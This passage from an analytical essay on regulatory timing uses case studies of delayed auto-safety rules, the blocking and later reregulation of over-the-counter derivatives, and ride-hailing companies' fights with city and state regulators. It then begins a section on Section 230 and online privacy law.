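That is probably much too high. NHTSA made the forecast when few people wore seat belts, and belt use rose sharply after states required it. For 2002, NHTSA credited airbags with saving about 2,500 lives and belts with about 14,600. At 2,500 a year, the 11-year delay would have led to about 27,000 deaths. This figure is also rough, because many older cars in 2002 still had no airbags, and early airbags endangered children and small adults, a risk Congress later told NHTSA to reduce. Mashaw and Harfst say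 only that thousands of people died because of the delay.

Estimates of what the 1966 act achieved vary even more. The Levin Center repeats a campaign group's figure of more than 3.5 million lives saved by 2014. NHTSA estimated that all vehicle safety technology, including voluntary improvements, saved 328,551 lives from 1960 to 2002. It also calculated that nearly three-quarters of the fall in occupant deaths per mile over that period would have happened without this technology.

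### Passing a statute and making it effective

Congress can pass a statute during a brief period of political support, because it needs a majority only on the days when it votes. Making the statute effective requires support for much longer, because the agency needs a willing administration, evidence that will satisfy judges and enough time to finish its rules. Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA under President Carter, strongly supported new standards but left many of them incomplete. Mashaw and Harfst conclude that NHTSA's procedures made it hard for even the most committed regulator to complete a rule within one presidential term. An election can therefore end the chance to finish a rule, whether or not the industry has grown.

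A government deciding whether to wait must consider whether it could still pass a statute later and then turn it into an effective rule. In the worked example, waiting is better than acting now only if the option to regulate has more than a one-third chance of surviving. Even if the government is 90 percent sure that it can pass a statute later, the chance of then turning it into an effective rule must be above 37 percent. An early statute would also need effective rules, so that need favours acting now only if delay makes the rules harder to adopt.

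The option to regulate can also survive in a weaker form. When NHTSA returned to writing significant rules after 2000, it mostly required what manufacturers were already doing. About 98 percent of the electronic stability control systems already in use met its 2007 standard. Financial companies also won concessions after a reform law passed.

Congress can avoid some of these problems by writing a rule's content and deadline into the statute, as it did for airbags in 1991. Courts do not require Congress to justify a statute with evidence in the way they require an agency to justify a rule. But legislators then have to choose the remedy while the opportunity to regulate lasts, when they may know less than the agency would know later.

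## Over-the-counter derivatives, 1998 to 2010 and after

Congress can also pass a statute that stops an agency from making rules, as it did for over-the-counter derivatives in 2000. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a bond. Over-the-counter derivatives are agreed privately between two parties instead of traded on an exchange. Outsiders cannot see who owes what to whom, so one firm's failure can cause unexpected losses at others.

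### The 1998 proposal

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are derivatives traded on exchanges. In January 1993 it exempted most swaps, in which two parties exchange streams of payments, from nearly all its rules, but kept those against fraud and manipulation. By mid-1997 the face value of the main interest-rate and currency contracts was $28.7 trillion, more than two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994.

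In May 1998 the CFTC, chaired by Brooksley Born, asked whether the exemptions still made sense. Its *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) noted that government auditors had identified 360 substantial losses by users of derivatives. It invited comments on topics including clearing, capital, record-keeping and reporting. The agency proposed no rule, promised that any new restrictions would not apply to existing contracts, and said it had "no preconceived result in mind".

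Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), publicly objected to the paper the day the CFTC issued it. Four weeks later they sent Congress a bill to stop the CFTC from making new rules on swaps while officials studied the market. According to the Treasury Department, the bill would have barred even policy statements that restricted swaps.

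Lawrence Summers, the deputy treasury secretary, explained their reasons in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*. The CFTC could regulate swaps only if they were legally futures. But if they were futures, some swaps based on securities would be illegal outside an exchange, and courts might refuse to enforce them. Even asking whether swaps were futures could therefore unsettle existing contracts. Summers said that for ten years there had been an implicit consensus to let the market grow without settling its legal status. That growth had made the question more dangerous, because each new contract increased the amount that depended on the answer.

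Born objected to the attempts to restrain her agency, telling a House committee in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998) that a similar bill would prevent the CFTC from acting in an emergency. She promised to propose no new rules before Congress reconvened in January, but American Banker's *Regulator Thumped for Refusing 1-Year Swaps Rule Delay* reports that she refused to wait longer. InvestmentNews reports that Jim Leach, the House Banking Committee chairman, said the agency knew less about financial markets than the regulators opposing it.

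### A warning, then a moratorium

In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed after Russia defaulted on its debt. At the end of August the fund had about $2.3 billion of capital and derivatives with a face value of about $1.4 trillion. Each bank knew what the fund owed it but not what the fund owed others. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a sudden failure would spread losses through the markets. It brought the fund's main creditors together, and fourteen firms put about $3.6 billion into the fund.

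This was close to an ideal warning for a government waiting to learn, because it exposed the danger of hidden debts at little public cost while an agency was already asking about remedies. But Congress went ahead with the restriction. According to American Banker's *In Brief*, the chairmen of the two agriculture committees, which oversee the CFTC, had asked for a one-year moratorium in a must-pass spending bill a week before the rescue. On 21 October President Clinton signed a spending law that included a moratorium of about six months.

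Born left office in June 1999. That November a group of the main financial regulators, including her successor, unanimously recommended excluding most swaps between large, sophisticated parties from the CFTC's governing law. The House passed a bill along these lines by 377 votes to 4 in October 2000, and Congress put a revised version into another spending law that December.

The Commodity Futures Modernization Act removed most financial derivatives between large parties from regulation and prevented states from applying their old gambling laws to them. It also barred the SEC from requiring, as a precaution against fraud, reports on swaps based on securities. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* notes that the CFTC kept its authority over futures traded on exchanges. For private contracts, however, the Act closed the option to regulate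 and cut off one source of evidence about whether regulation would be needed.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is an organisation of central banks. Its *Central Bank Survey of Foreign Exchange and Derivatives Market Activity 1998* (1999) gives the size of the world market when the dispute began, and the table adds BIS figures for later years. Face value is the amount used to calculate payments, and it greatly exceeds the money at risk. Market value is roughly what it would cost to replace all the contracts at current prices.

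| Date | Face value | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | $72 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| December 2000 | $95 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| June 2008 | $673 trillion | $20 trillion |
| December 2008 | $598 trillion | $35 trillion |

The face value of over-the-counter derivatives grew by about a third between mid-1998 and the end of 2000, then increased sevenfold by mid-2008. The industry was large enough to defeat regulation in 2000, but most of its growth came afterwards. That later growth cannot explain why the chance to regulate was lost, though it made a later rule harder to write.

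### Belief and industry pressure

Banks and dealers wanted the CFTC to stop. A managing director at J.P. Morgan called the proposed moratorium a meaningful step to reassure banks that used swaps. Three weeks after the hedge fund's rescue, the Securities Industry Association, the dealers' trade group, still opposed the CFTC's approach in its *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998).

The officials also had their own reasons for opposing new regulation. Summers argued that the parties to these contracts were mostly sophisticated institutions that could protect themselves, and that anyone who wanted more regulation had to show that it was needed. The SEC preferred a voluntary system that it had helped large securities firms design, and it objected to "a vast, new scheme to regulate this market". Greenspan had long believed that banks would monitor one another. In October 2008 he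 told Congress that he had been wrong to rely on banks' self-interest to protect their shareholders.

Some scholars doubt that interest-group pressure explains the wider turn to deregulation. *Upending the New Deal Regulatory Regime*, a 2022 study of testimony at congressional hearings, finds that demands from allied interest groups do not adequately explain why Democrats dismantled major financial rules in the early 1980s. Deregulatory ideas were already common among officials before the 1998 dispute.

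But the officials' beliefs are hard to separate from industry pressure, because much of their evidence came from the industry. Summers said discussions with market participants suggested that business was starting to move abroad, and his examples included an unnamed software company that had reportedly chosen Britain. He also cited the market's size and importance as a reason for caution. An official could therefore sincerely oppose regulation because a growing industry had told him it would be harmful.

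Rubin's later account suggests that some officials had doubts. He told the *New York Times* in 2008 that he had favoured tighter requirements on derivatives, but that the industry opposed them and there was no way to mobilise public opinion. On this account, industry opposition and a lack of public attention prevented tighter regulation even though the treasury secretary saw a risk.

### What the lobbying studies found

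The best statistical evidence concerns mortgages, which were at the centre of the 2008 crisis. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) combined federal lobbying records with data on almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas. Between 2000 and 2007, lenders that lobbied on mortgage and securities rules made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes than other lenders did. The difference was about 8 percent of the average loan-to-income ratio, after allowing for lender size, business type and local conditions.

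Loans also performed worse where these lenders had expanded fastest. A one-standard-deviation increase in the growth of their market share was associated with a 2008 delinquency rate almost 1.5 percentage points higher. Lenders that lobbied only on unrelated financial issues did not show this pattern, so a general interest in politics probably does not explain it. When states passed laws against predatory lending, the lenders that lobbied most cut their loan-to-income ratios more than others did, which suggests they had been taking more risk.

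Igan and colleagues still warn against reading the results as cause and effect, because risky lenders may simply have more reason to lobby. They tried to address this by using the distance between each lender's headquarters and Washington as a measure of how costly lobbying was. The link between lobbying and delinquency remained, but the method works only if that distance has no other connection with local lending conditions.

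Igan and Mishra's *Three's Company* (2011) tracked 790 legislators in Congress across 47 financial bills between 1999 and 2006, including versions of the 2000 derivatives act, and recorded when they switched to the deregulatory side between successive versions of a proposal. A one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying was associated with a 37-percentage-point rise in the probability of switching. Lobbying by someone who had previously worked for the legislator, or for a committee the legislator sat on, was associated with a rise of 2.5 points.

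The 37-point figure is hard to take literally, since legislators switched positions in only 6 percent of the observations. Only ten of the bills had recorded votes, so Igan and Mishra inferred positions on the rest from whether a legislator had sponsored the bill. They acknowledge that companies may have lobbied hardest on bills where legislators were already likely to switch, and say their evidence of causation is not definitive.

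They also report that five of the 32 bills loosening regulation became law, while none of the 15 bills tightening it did. But most bills of either kind fail, and if the five that passed had been picked at random from the 47, all five would have been loosening bills about 13 percent of the time. The gap in spending is more striking, since financial firms spent an average of about $4 million lobbying on a bill and consumer groups only about $20,000, as Olson's theory would predict.

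None of this shows that lobbying decided the 2000 act. The House voted 377 to 4 in favour, so changing a few votes would have made no difference. Industry influence is more likely to have mattered earlier, when officials and committee chairmen were deciding which bill Congress would consider.

### The crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act

In September 2008 the insurer American International Group (AIG) nearly failed. It had sold many *credit default swaps*, in which the seller promises to pay if a borrower defaults, and many of these covered securities backed by mortgages. As those securities lost value and AIG's own credit rating fell, buyers of the swaps demanded collateral AIG could not supply. The government lent AIG $85 billion on 16 September and later raised its total commitments to about $182 billion. The government eventually recovered the money with a profit.

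The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 2000 act a key turning point on the way to the crisis. But it is uncertain how much of the crisis Born's agency could have prevented. The market for credit default swaps was tiny in 1998, bad mortgages would have caused heavy losses anyway, and a federal banking regulator that already supervised AIG's parent company had failed to stop it. Rules requiring collateral from the start would probably have limited how much protection AIG could sell, but they would have done less about the mortgages.

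The Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed on 21 July 2010, reversed much of the 2000 act. It required dealers to register, hold capital against their swaps and report them to databases. Standard swaps had to go through a clearinghouse, a company that stands between buyer and seller, collects collateral from both and pays if one defaults. The CFTC had asked about most of these measures in 1998. Congress adopted them 12 years later, despite some 3,000 lobbyists working on the bill, by the count in Type Investigations' *Wall Street Defanged Dodd-Frank* (2013).

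The industry then turned to the detailed rules. Pagliari's *The Second Half* follows the disputes over clearinghouses, trading platforms and who would count as a swap dealer. Regulators first proposed that firms dealing in more than $100 million of swaps a year would have to register, but in 2012 they set the initial threshold at $8 billion. The first clearing requirements took effect in March 2013. The SEC's rules for registering dealers in swaps based on securities did not take effect until 2021.

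One provision would have made banks with insured deposits move some of their riskier swaps into separate companies. Congress repealed most of it in December 2014, before it took effect, through another spending bill that had to pass. TIME reported that Citigroup lobbyists had drafted parts of an earlier version of the repeal. It also found that House Democrats who had received more money from financial companies were more likely to vote for the spending bill. But many members also wanted to avoid a government shutdown. The provision also had weaknesses, and Ben Bernanke, while chairman of the Federal Reserve, had doubted that moving the swaps would make banking groups safer.

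Repeated votes give better evidence because comparing the same members over time rules out some fixed differences between them. Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen (2017), in *Fifty Shades of Green*, studied five House votes between 2013 and 2015 to weaken Dodd-Frank and tried to trace campaign money from every source. Some Democrats who had supported the original act sided with the banks. According to The Intercept's *How Much Does a Politician Cost?* (2017), each additional $100,000 from the financial industry was associated with 13.9 percent higher odds that a Democrat would break with the party. However, donors may have given more to members who were already changing sides.

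### The regulatory sine curve

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), the law professor John Coffee expected reforms like these to weaken. He started from Olson's point that small groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. In a crisis, ambitious politicians organise the public and pass strict laws. When attention fades, the industry regains its advantage, and the laws are implemented hesitantly, enforced weakly and eventually repealed. Coffee calls this cycle the "regulatory sine curve".

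The cycle combines the two explanations for closed windows, since public attention opens the window for regulation and organised interests close it again. Coffee's *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018) traces the cycle back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. Its clearest modern example is a section of Dodd-Frank that required regulators to restrain bankers' bonuses. They drafted rules in 2011 and 2016 but adopted neither, and another attempt in 2024 stalled.

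A 2018 law then raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee thought the old threshold was too low but warned that the new one might be too high. Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before the crisis, would have fallen between the two. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter standards to banks with more than $100 billion in assets, but Coffee expected it to use this power sparingly.

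Silicon Valley Bank tested that warning. It had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. Its chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the looser rules it adopted after the 2018 law and its less assertive supervision had made the bank harder to oversee effectively.

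The next stage fits the theory less well. Coffee's cycle predicts tougher rules after a crisis, and in July 2023 regulators did propose raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent. Banks campaigned against the plan, regulators offered in September 2024 to halve the increase for the largest banks, and the original proposal never took effect. In November 2025 regulators instead loosened a limit on borrowing by the largest banks, effective April 2026. The 2023 bank failures had therefore produced no lasting tightening of capital rules. One likely reason is that the government protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, so few voters lost money and there was less public anger to drive reform.

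The derivatives rules have lasted better. By mid-2018 about three-quarters of interest-rate derivatives by face value went through clearinghouses. Finadium's *BIS says notional of OTC derivatives increases to $595 trillion* reports that market value had fallen to near $10 trillion, partly because of structural changes in the market. Clearing may have lasted because dealers had already paid to adapt to it and clearinghouses earned money from it, as Coate and Morris's model would predict. Limits on bonuses did not create a comparable group of supporters.

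The legal scholar Roberta Romano takes nearly the opposite view of the cycle. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* argues that laws passed in a crisis tend to be badly designed but are hard to repeal, because the US political system favours the status quo. Regulation therefore builds up from one crisis to the next. The record since 2010 partly supports both writers. Most of Dodd-Frank is still law, as Romano would expect, but regulators and Congress have loosened many of the requirements that cost banks most.

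Coffee's theory is also vague about timing. Major US reforms from the 1930s lasted about half a century, while the retreat from Dodd-Frank began within a few years. A cycle of unknown length is hard to disprove and of limited use to a government estimating λ. Coffee thought Europe was better protected because no single election could change control of its institutions. But competition can spread weaker rules from one country to others. The European Union has since postponed new capital rules for banks' trading until 2027, partly because the United States had not adopted its own version.

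### When the window reopens after the harm

A crisis can restore the option to regulate, but a government that waited in order to prevent the crisis has already failed. How much it can still gain by regulating depends on how quickly the harm occurs. Pollution and smoking do damage over decades, so a rule adopted after the first clear evidence can prevent much of the harm. A financial crisis does much of its damage within a year or two, and Dodd-Frank came too late to prevent any of the losses of 2008. In the worked example, waiting is better than acting at once only if the later rule prevents more than 60 percent of second-period damage.

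The law's main benefit had to come from making later crises less likely or less severe, which depends on its staying strong until the next one. If crises arrive at random, once every 25 years on average, a law that stays at full strength for eight years has a 27 percent chance of still being strong when the next crisis comes, compared with 86 percent for one that lasts 50 years. Coffee's cycle therefore reduces the value of a reopened window for regulation in two ways, because the rule arrives after one crisis and may have weakened before the next.

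A government that waits needs to be able to regulate if the product proves harmful, and to do so before most of the harm occurs. The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management gave a warning that early, but it did not create enough public pressure to overcome the opposition to regulation. A model will overstate the value of waiting if it assumes the government can still regulate because a catastrophe would eventually make regulation possible again.

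Regulating after a failed period of deregulation also differs from regulating at the start. Molk and Rowell (2016), in *Reregulation and the Regulatory Timeline*, point out that the later regulator can learn from what went wrong but inherits an industry shaped by earlier decisions. In 2010 Congress knew how AIG had failed, but it had to regulate a market roughly eight times as large by face value as in 1998, with banks and customers around the world relying on existing contracts.

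Molk and Rowell suggest building data collection into present policies to make later decisions easier. A reporting requirement in 1998 would have left the market mostly free while letting regulators see where debts were building up. Data collection instead began after the crisis and went slowly. In March 2013, nearly three years after Dodd-Frank, a CFTC commissioner said that the agency still could not use its new swaps data to find the "London Whale" trades, on which JPMorgan Chase had lost more than $6 billion the year before.

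## Ride-hailing companies and city rules

Swaps dealers persuaded Congress to protect a market that already existed, whereas ride-hailing companies often started in places where their business was arguably illegal, then used their customers to get the law changed. Uber and Lyft run apps that connect passengers with drivers and take a share of each fare. Most large cities already required taxis to have licences, and many limited the number of licences and set fares. Uber reportedly ignored regulators in San Francisco, its first city, when they ordered it to stop, and carried on in the same way elsewhere.

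### Customers as political support

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) defines a regulatory entrepreneur as a business whose plan depends on changing the law. Companies have long lobbied, but mostly to protect products they could already sell. A regulatory entrepreneur starts selling in a legal grey area, or breaks the law, and tries to become "too big to ban" before officials respond. It may not need a new statute, because a reliable promise not to enforce the old one works just as well.

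Spending on growth can therefore win a company political support as well as customers. Uber cut fares by 25 percent in San Francisco and Los Angeles and made up the difference to drivers. Its passengers could also help it politically. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, the company sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds emailed him. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave its drivers alone.

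Olson would expect taxi passengers to lose such fights, because each has too little at stake to organise. An app reduces the effort of taking part to a tap on a screen. But the company chooses when to ask and what the message says, so it organises passengers only for causes it shares. Barry and Pollman think the method suits businesses that can add users quickly, reach them often and appeal to many people. Most of their examples are famous companies, so it is hard to know how often the strategy fails.

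In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2019) argue that large platforms have influence even when they don't campaign. Politicians expect voters to be angry if a rule takes away a service they use every day, so they avoid proposing one. This protection weakens when an issue sets users against the company, or leads people to think as citizens instead of as consumers. It also depends on where users vote. Airbnb's guests mostly live outside the cities they visit, which helps explain why many cities have regulated Airbnb more strictly than Uber. Culpepper and Thelen offer these cases as illustrations and say that platforms are too new for a systematic test.

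### New York's cap, proposed in 2015 and adopted in 2018

In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, backed a bill to limit the growth of large car services to 1 percent for a year while the city studied congestion. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait under the mayor's plan and sent them to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. Uber also ran television advertisements accusing the mayor of serving the yellow taxi industry. WNYC's *Uber and City Broker an 11th Hour Deal* lists that industry among his biggest donors. The state governor and the city comptroller also opposed the cap.

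On 22 July 2015, New York City shelved a bill to cap Uber's growth. In return, Uber agreed to supply trip data for a four-month study and to keep growing at roughly its current rate, according to *De Blasio Drops Plan to Cap Uber's Growth, For Now* (Mays, 2015).

Uber's campaign helped defeat the bill, but the evidence for a cap was also weak. The City of New York's *For-Hire Vehicle Transportation Study* (2016) found that average speeds in central Manhattan had fallen by nearly 10 percent in two years. It attributed this mainly to deliveries, construction and population growth. App-based cars were largely replacing yellow taxi trips, so they added little traffic. The study warned that congestion could grow modestly if the apps drew people away from public transport. If congestion had been the only concern, a government following the option model could reasonably have waited.

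The number of cars then rose much faster than the cap would have allowed. The table combines city figures from BNN Bloomberg's *New York approves first U.S. cap on Uber, app-based cab drivers* (2018) and The Christian Science Monitor's *NYC moves to regulate app-based ride services with cap on vehicles* (2018).

| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| App-based vehicle licences | 12,600 | more than 80,000 |
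| All for-hire vehicles | 63,000 | more than 100,000 |

Other counts use different definitions. WNYC, for example, reported in July 2015 that Uber alone was dispatching 25,000 cars. But every count shows rapid growth, and that growth changed some experts' minds. Bruce Schaller, a leading authority on the city's taxis, opposed the 2015 cap but supported the new one.

Drivers' problems had also become harder to ignore. The price of a *medallion*, the licence needed to run a yellow taxi, had fallen from more than $1 million to $200,000 or less, and six taxi and car-service drivers had killed themselves within a year. Parrott (2018), in *A Policy U-turn Steers toward a New Day*, traces the city's change of course to a rule that required the app companies to share detailed data on trips and drivers' earnings. He and Michael Reich used the data to find that 85 percent of app drivers earned less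 than $17.22 an hour after expenses, the equivalent of a $15 minimum wage with some paid time off. Parrott is describing the influence of his own study, but the data requirement is a good example of a small measure that makes later regulation easier.

On 8 August 2018 the New York City Council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing new licences for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. It also ordered a minimum pay standard for app drivers. Gothamist's *New York City Council Passes Year-Long Cap On Uber* (2018) reports that the council's speaker, Corey Johnson, admitted the council had made the wrong decision in 2015. Uber fought the cap less forcefully than before and supported the pay standard.

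The industry's growth had made a cap easier to pass in one respect, because it had created tens of thousands of drivers who might benefit from one. Each new car took business from the drivers already on the road. The Independent Drivers Guild, which represents app drivers, welcomed the legislation. Passengers also had less reason to object, because a freeze on new licences left every existing car in service.

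But the delay had made the cap less useful. The 2018 freeze was stricter on paper than the 1 percent limit, but it came after the number of app-based licences had grown more than sixfold. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission and Department of Transportation's *Improving Efficiency and Managing Growth in New York’s For-Hire Vehicle Sector* (2019) projected that keeping the number of licences at its August 2018 level would reduce the time for-hire vehicles spent on central Manhattan's streets at the evening peak by only 4 percent compared with having no limit. It would also make waits outside the centre 15 percent longer. These effects were in addition to those of the new pay rules and a state surcharge on trips.

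In the same model, limiting the time drivers spent without passengers reduced peak vehicle time in the centre by 21 percent. The city adopted such a limit in August 2019, but a legal challenge kept it from taking effect. The licence freeze stayed in force through repeated extensions, and 96,114 vehicles had licences by the time of the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2022 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2022). The city had therefore regained the option to regulate after three years, but the freeze could slow growth more easily than reverse it.

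### Austin and the move to state capitals

New York could adopt its own cap because the state's 2017 law on ride-hailing left the city's powers in place. Austin, Texas, had no such protection when its council required ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint-based criminal checks in December 2015. A group funded by Uber and Lyft gathered 65,000 signatures in three weeks to force a referendum on replacing the city's rules. The companies spent more than $8 million on the campaign, while an opposing group spent just over $100,000, according to WTSP.

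On 7 May 2016, 55.7 percent of voters in Austin rejected Uber and Lyft's proposal, even though the companies had outspent the opposition by about 80 to one. Austin Monitor's *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated* (2016) puts turnout at about 17 percent. Uber and Lyft stopped operating in the city two days after the vote, and smaller services took their place.

The companies then won in the state legislature. On 29 May 2017, Governor Greg Abbott signed a law that replaced local ride-hailing rules across Texas. According to Reason (2017), the law's key feature was that it had no fingerprint requirement. The Texas Tribune reported that Uber and Lyft returned to Austin the same day. Austin's rule had lasted little more than a year after the city's voters endorsed it.

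Many other states did the same. The National League of Cities, which represents local governments, counted 37 states with laws preempting local ride-hailing rules in 2017 and 41 in 2018. These laws removed different powers, and some left cities in control of matters such as airport pick-ups. Tobacco companies had used state preemption in the same way against local smoking rules.

Company lobbying was only one reason for these laws. Trips cross city boundaries, so there is a practical case for a single set of rules. Texas's Republican leaders also disliked local regulation more broadly, and in 2015 they had overridden city bans on fracking. Still, the laws suited the companies, which could deal with one legislature instead of dozens of councils. States could still impose stricter rules, so in Texas the option to regulate moved from the cities to the state. But cities could no longer test different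 rules, which made it harder to learn whether fingerprint checks improved safety.

### Drivers' employment status in California

California had moved ride-hailing regulation to the state level early, in 2013, when its utilities commission created a category for the companies. The larger dispute there was whether drivers were employees, entitled to a minimum wage, overtime, unemployment insurance and compensation for injuries. Assembly Bill 5, enacted in September 2019, makes a worker an employee unless the company shows that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. Ride-hailing companies would struggle to show that driving passengers was outside their usual business.

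Uber and Lyft did not reclassify their drivers as employees. In August 2020 a judge ordered them to do so, and both threatened to suspend service in California before an appeals court put the order on hold. Meanwhile, they and several delivery companies sponsored Proposition 22, a ballot measure to keep app-based drivers as independent contractors. In return, it offered some benefits, including money towards health insurance for many drivers and guaranteed pay of 120 percent of the minimum wage. The pay guarantee covered the time from accepting a job to finishing it, but not the time spent waiting for one.

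The companies spent about $205 million on the campaign and opponents about $20 million. The measure passed in November 2020 with 58.6 percent of the vote. Thelen said in an interview in Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers’ rights in California* that platforms' influence goes well beyond lobbying and campaign contributions. Uber used its app to warn passengers of higher prices and longer waits if the measure failed, but the effect of these messages, or of passengers' loyalty, cannot be separated from that of the heavy advertising at the same time. Austin's vote suggests that money alone does not decide such contests, though the two ballots asked different questions and California's took place during a presidential election.

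Proposition 22 allowed the legislature to amend it only by a seven-eighths majority in each chamber, and only in ways consistent with its purpose. The measure also prevented cities from making their own rules on matters such as drivers' pay. Opponents argued that voters had no power to remove drivers from the state's workers' compensation system, which the constitution places under the legislature's control. In July 2024 the California Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument. Treating drivers as employees would now probably require another ballot measure.

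California could still adopt a different rule. In 2023 a lower court had struck out a clause of Proposition 22 that would have required a seven-eighths majority to pass a law on drivers' collective bargaining. In October 2025, five years after voters passed Proposition 22, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1340, which lets more than 800,000 ride-hailing drivers join a union and negotiate, though they remain contractors without the rights they would have as employees. Uber and Lyft accepted the law as part of a deal that also reduced the insurance they had to carry for accidents caused by uninsured or underinsured drivers.

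### London, Denmark and the European Union

London used licences that expire. In September 2017 the city's transport authority refused to renew Uber's, citing failures in how the company reported serious crimes and checked drivers. More than 850,000 people signed a petition supporting Uber, and the company kept operating while it appealed. A court gave Uber a 15-month licence in June 2018 after the company changed its practices. The authority refused renewal again in November 2019, after finding that unauthorised drivers had used other people's accounts for at least 14,000 trips. A court granted an 18-month licence in 2020, and the authority granted a 30-month licence in 2022.

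London never removed Uber from its streets, so the company's popularity may have made an outright ban unrealistic. But each time Uber's licence expired, the company had to show again that it deserved permission to operate, and the authority could demand changes without a new law. Under Proposition 22, by contrast, the companies' preferred rule stays in force unless its opponents can assemble a very large majority or win another statewide vote.

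The courts decided British drivers' employment rights. A group of Uber drivers first won their case in 2016, and in February 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that they were "workers", a status between employee and self-employed that carries rights to the minimum wage and paid holiday. The court held that their working time included periods when they were logged in and ready to accept trips. The next month Uber extended worker status to its roughly 70,000 British drivers, but guaranteed the minimum wage only from when they accepted a trip. The ruling fits Culpepper and Thelen's view that courts pose a greater threat to platforms than legislatures do, because judges do not depend on passengers' votes.

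Uber's opponents in Denmark won over the public by focusing on the possibility that its drivers were evading tax, which helps pay for the country's generous welfare system. Culpepper and Thelen describe a union's comic videos about a driver called "Poul Uberman", whose work undermined services that his own family relied on. The videos drew more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Uber left in 2017 after a new law required taxi meters and seat sensors. It returned in 2025 by working with licensed taxi companies, so Denmark kept its rules without permanently losing the app.

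The European Union took longer and left much of the decision to national governments. In December 2021 the European Commission proposed that a platform worker should count as an employee if the company met at least two of five tests of control, unless the company could prove otherwise. Several governments resisted. The final directive, adopted in October 2024, keeps the presumption of employment but lets each country define when it applies. It also limits how companies can use automated systems to manage workers, for example by requiring a human to decide on dismissals. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

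Industry influence may explain part of the change. Uber files leaked in 2022 showed that Emmanuel Macron had privately helped the company when he was France's economy minister, and his government resisted the directive after he became president. But member states also have different labour laws, and governments often object to common European rules on employment. The change allows strict rules in one country and weak ones in another, and it lets companies lobby each government separately.

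### What passengers gained

An industry's defeat of a rule is a loss only if the rule would have done more good than harm. New York had limited the number of yellow taxis since 1937, and medallions had become worth more than $1 million because the limit kept competitors out. Snead (2015), in *De Blasio's Proposed Uber Restrictions Would Have Helped Cabs, Not New Yorkers*, saw the proposed cap as more protection for the taxi industry. Stigler had described a similar case, in which railways supported limits on trucks. Ride-hailing also served areas where taxis were scarce, and the civil rights leader Al Sharpton argued that it helped Black New Yorkers, whom yellow-taxi drivers often refused to pick up.

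Peter Cohen and colleagues, some of whom worked for Uber, estimated in 2016 that the company's cheapest standard service was worth $6.8 billion more to American passengers in 2015 than they paid for it. If cities had strictly enforced their old taxi limits from the start, they would have prevented most of that benefit and learned less about whether the limits were still useful. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) goes further and presents this kind of lawbreaking as an overlooked source of "democratic feedback and dynamism".

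But a service's popularity is better evidence of its value to passengers than of its effects on other people. Passengers notice the fare and the wait, but they have less reason to consider the traffic delay their trip causes or the driver's hourly earnings after expenses. The democratic argument is also weak in Austin's case, where voters made a clear decision and the state overrode it. Blocking a quota that protects taxi owners may have been no loss, but companies can use the same methods to defeat rules on pay or congestion.

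*Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) suggests that regulators should normally be neutral between established companies and new ones. New York could have applied this principle early by relaxing the taxi limit for everyone and charging all vehicles for the congestion they caused. Instead, it kept selling medallions as a scarce privilege until 2014, while admitting thousands of competitors under different rules. Many of those who lost money were drivers who had borrowed to buy a medallion. The city agreed to guarantee reduced loans for them in 2021, after many owners had gone bankrupt.

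## Social media and personal data

Every city that dealt with Uber had its own taxi trade, traffic and employment law. Meta, Google and a few other American companies offer nearly the same services everywhere, which makes it easier to compare how governments treated them. The European Union and Australia adopted strict rules when these companies were already among the largest in the world. In the United States, a federal agency asked for a general privacy law in 2000, and Congress has still not passed one.

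### A legal shield and an abandoned proposal

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Someone defamed in a Facebook post can sue the author but generally not Facebook. Another clause protects services that remove material in good faith. In 1995 a New York court had held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. The sponsors of Section 230 wanted to let services moderate without that risk. The section also overrides conflicting state laws. Its main exceptions are federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking.

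The online industry was small in 1996, when Congress passed Section 230, which protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Google was founded two years later, and Facebook eight years later. A federal appeals court read the protection broadly in 1997, and companies then built large businesses on other people's posts. Coate and Morris's model would predict that these companies fight to keep the protection.

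Congress had a chance to regulate personal data while the industry was still small. In May 2000 the FTC voted three to two to ask for a law requiring commercial websites to tell visitors what data they collected, give them a choice about its use, let them see their own data, and keep that data secure. The agency had previously relied on companies to regulate themselves, but its survey found that only 20 percent of the sites that collected personal data followed all four practices even in part.

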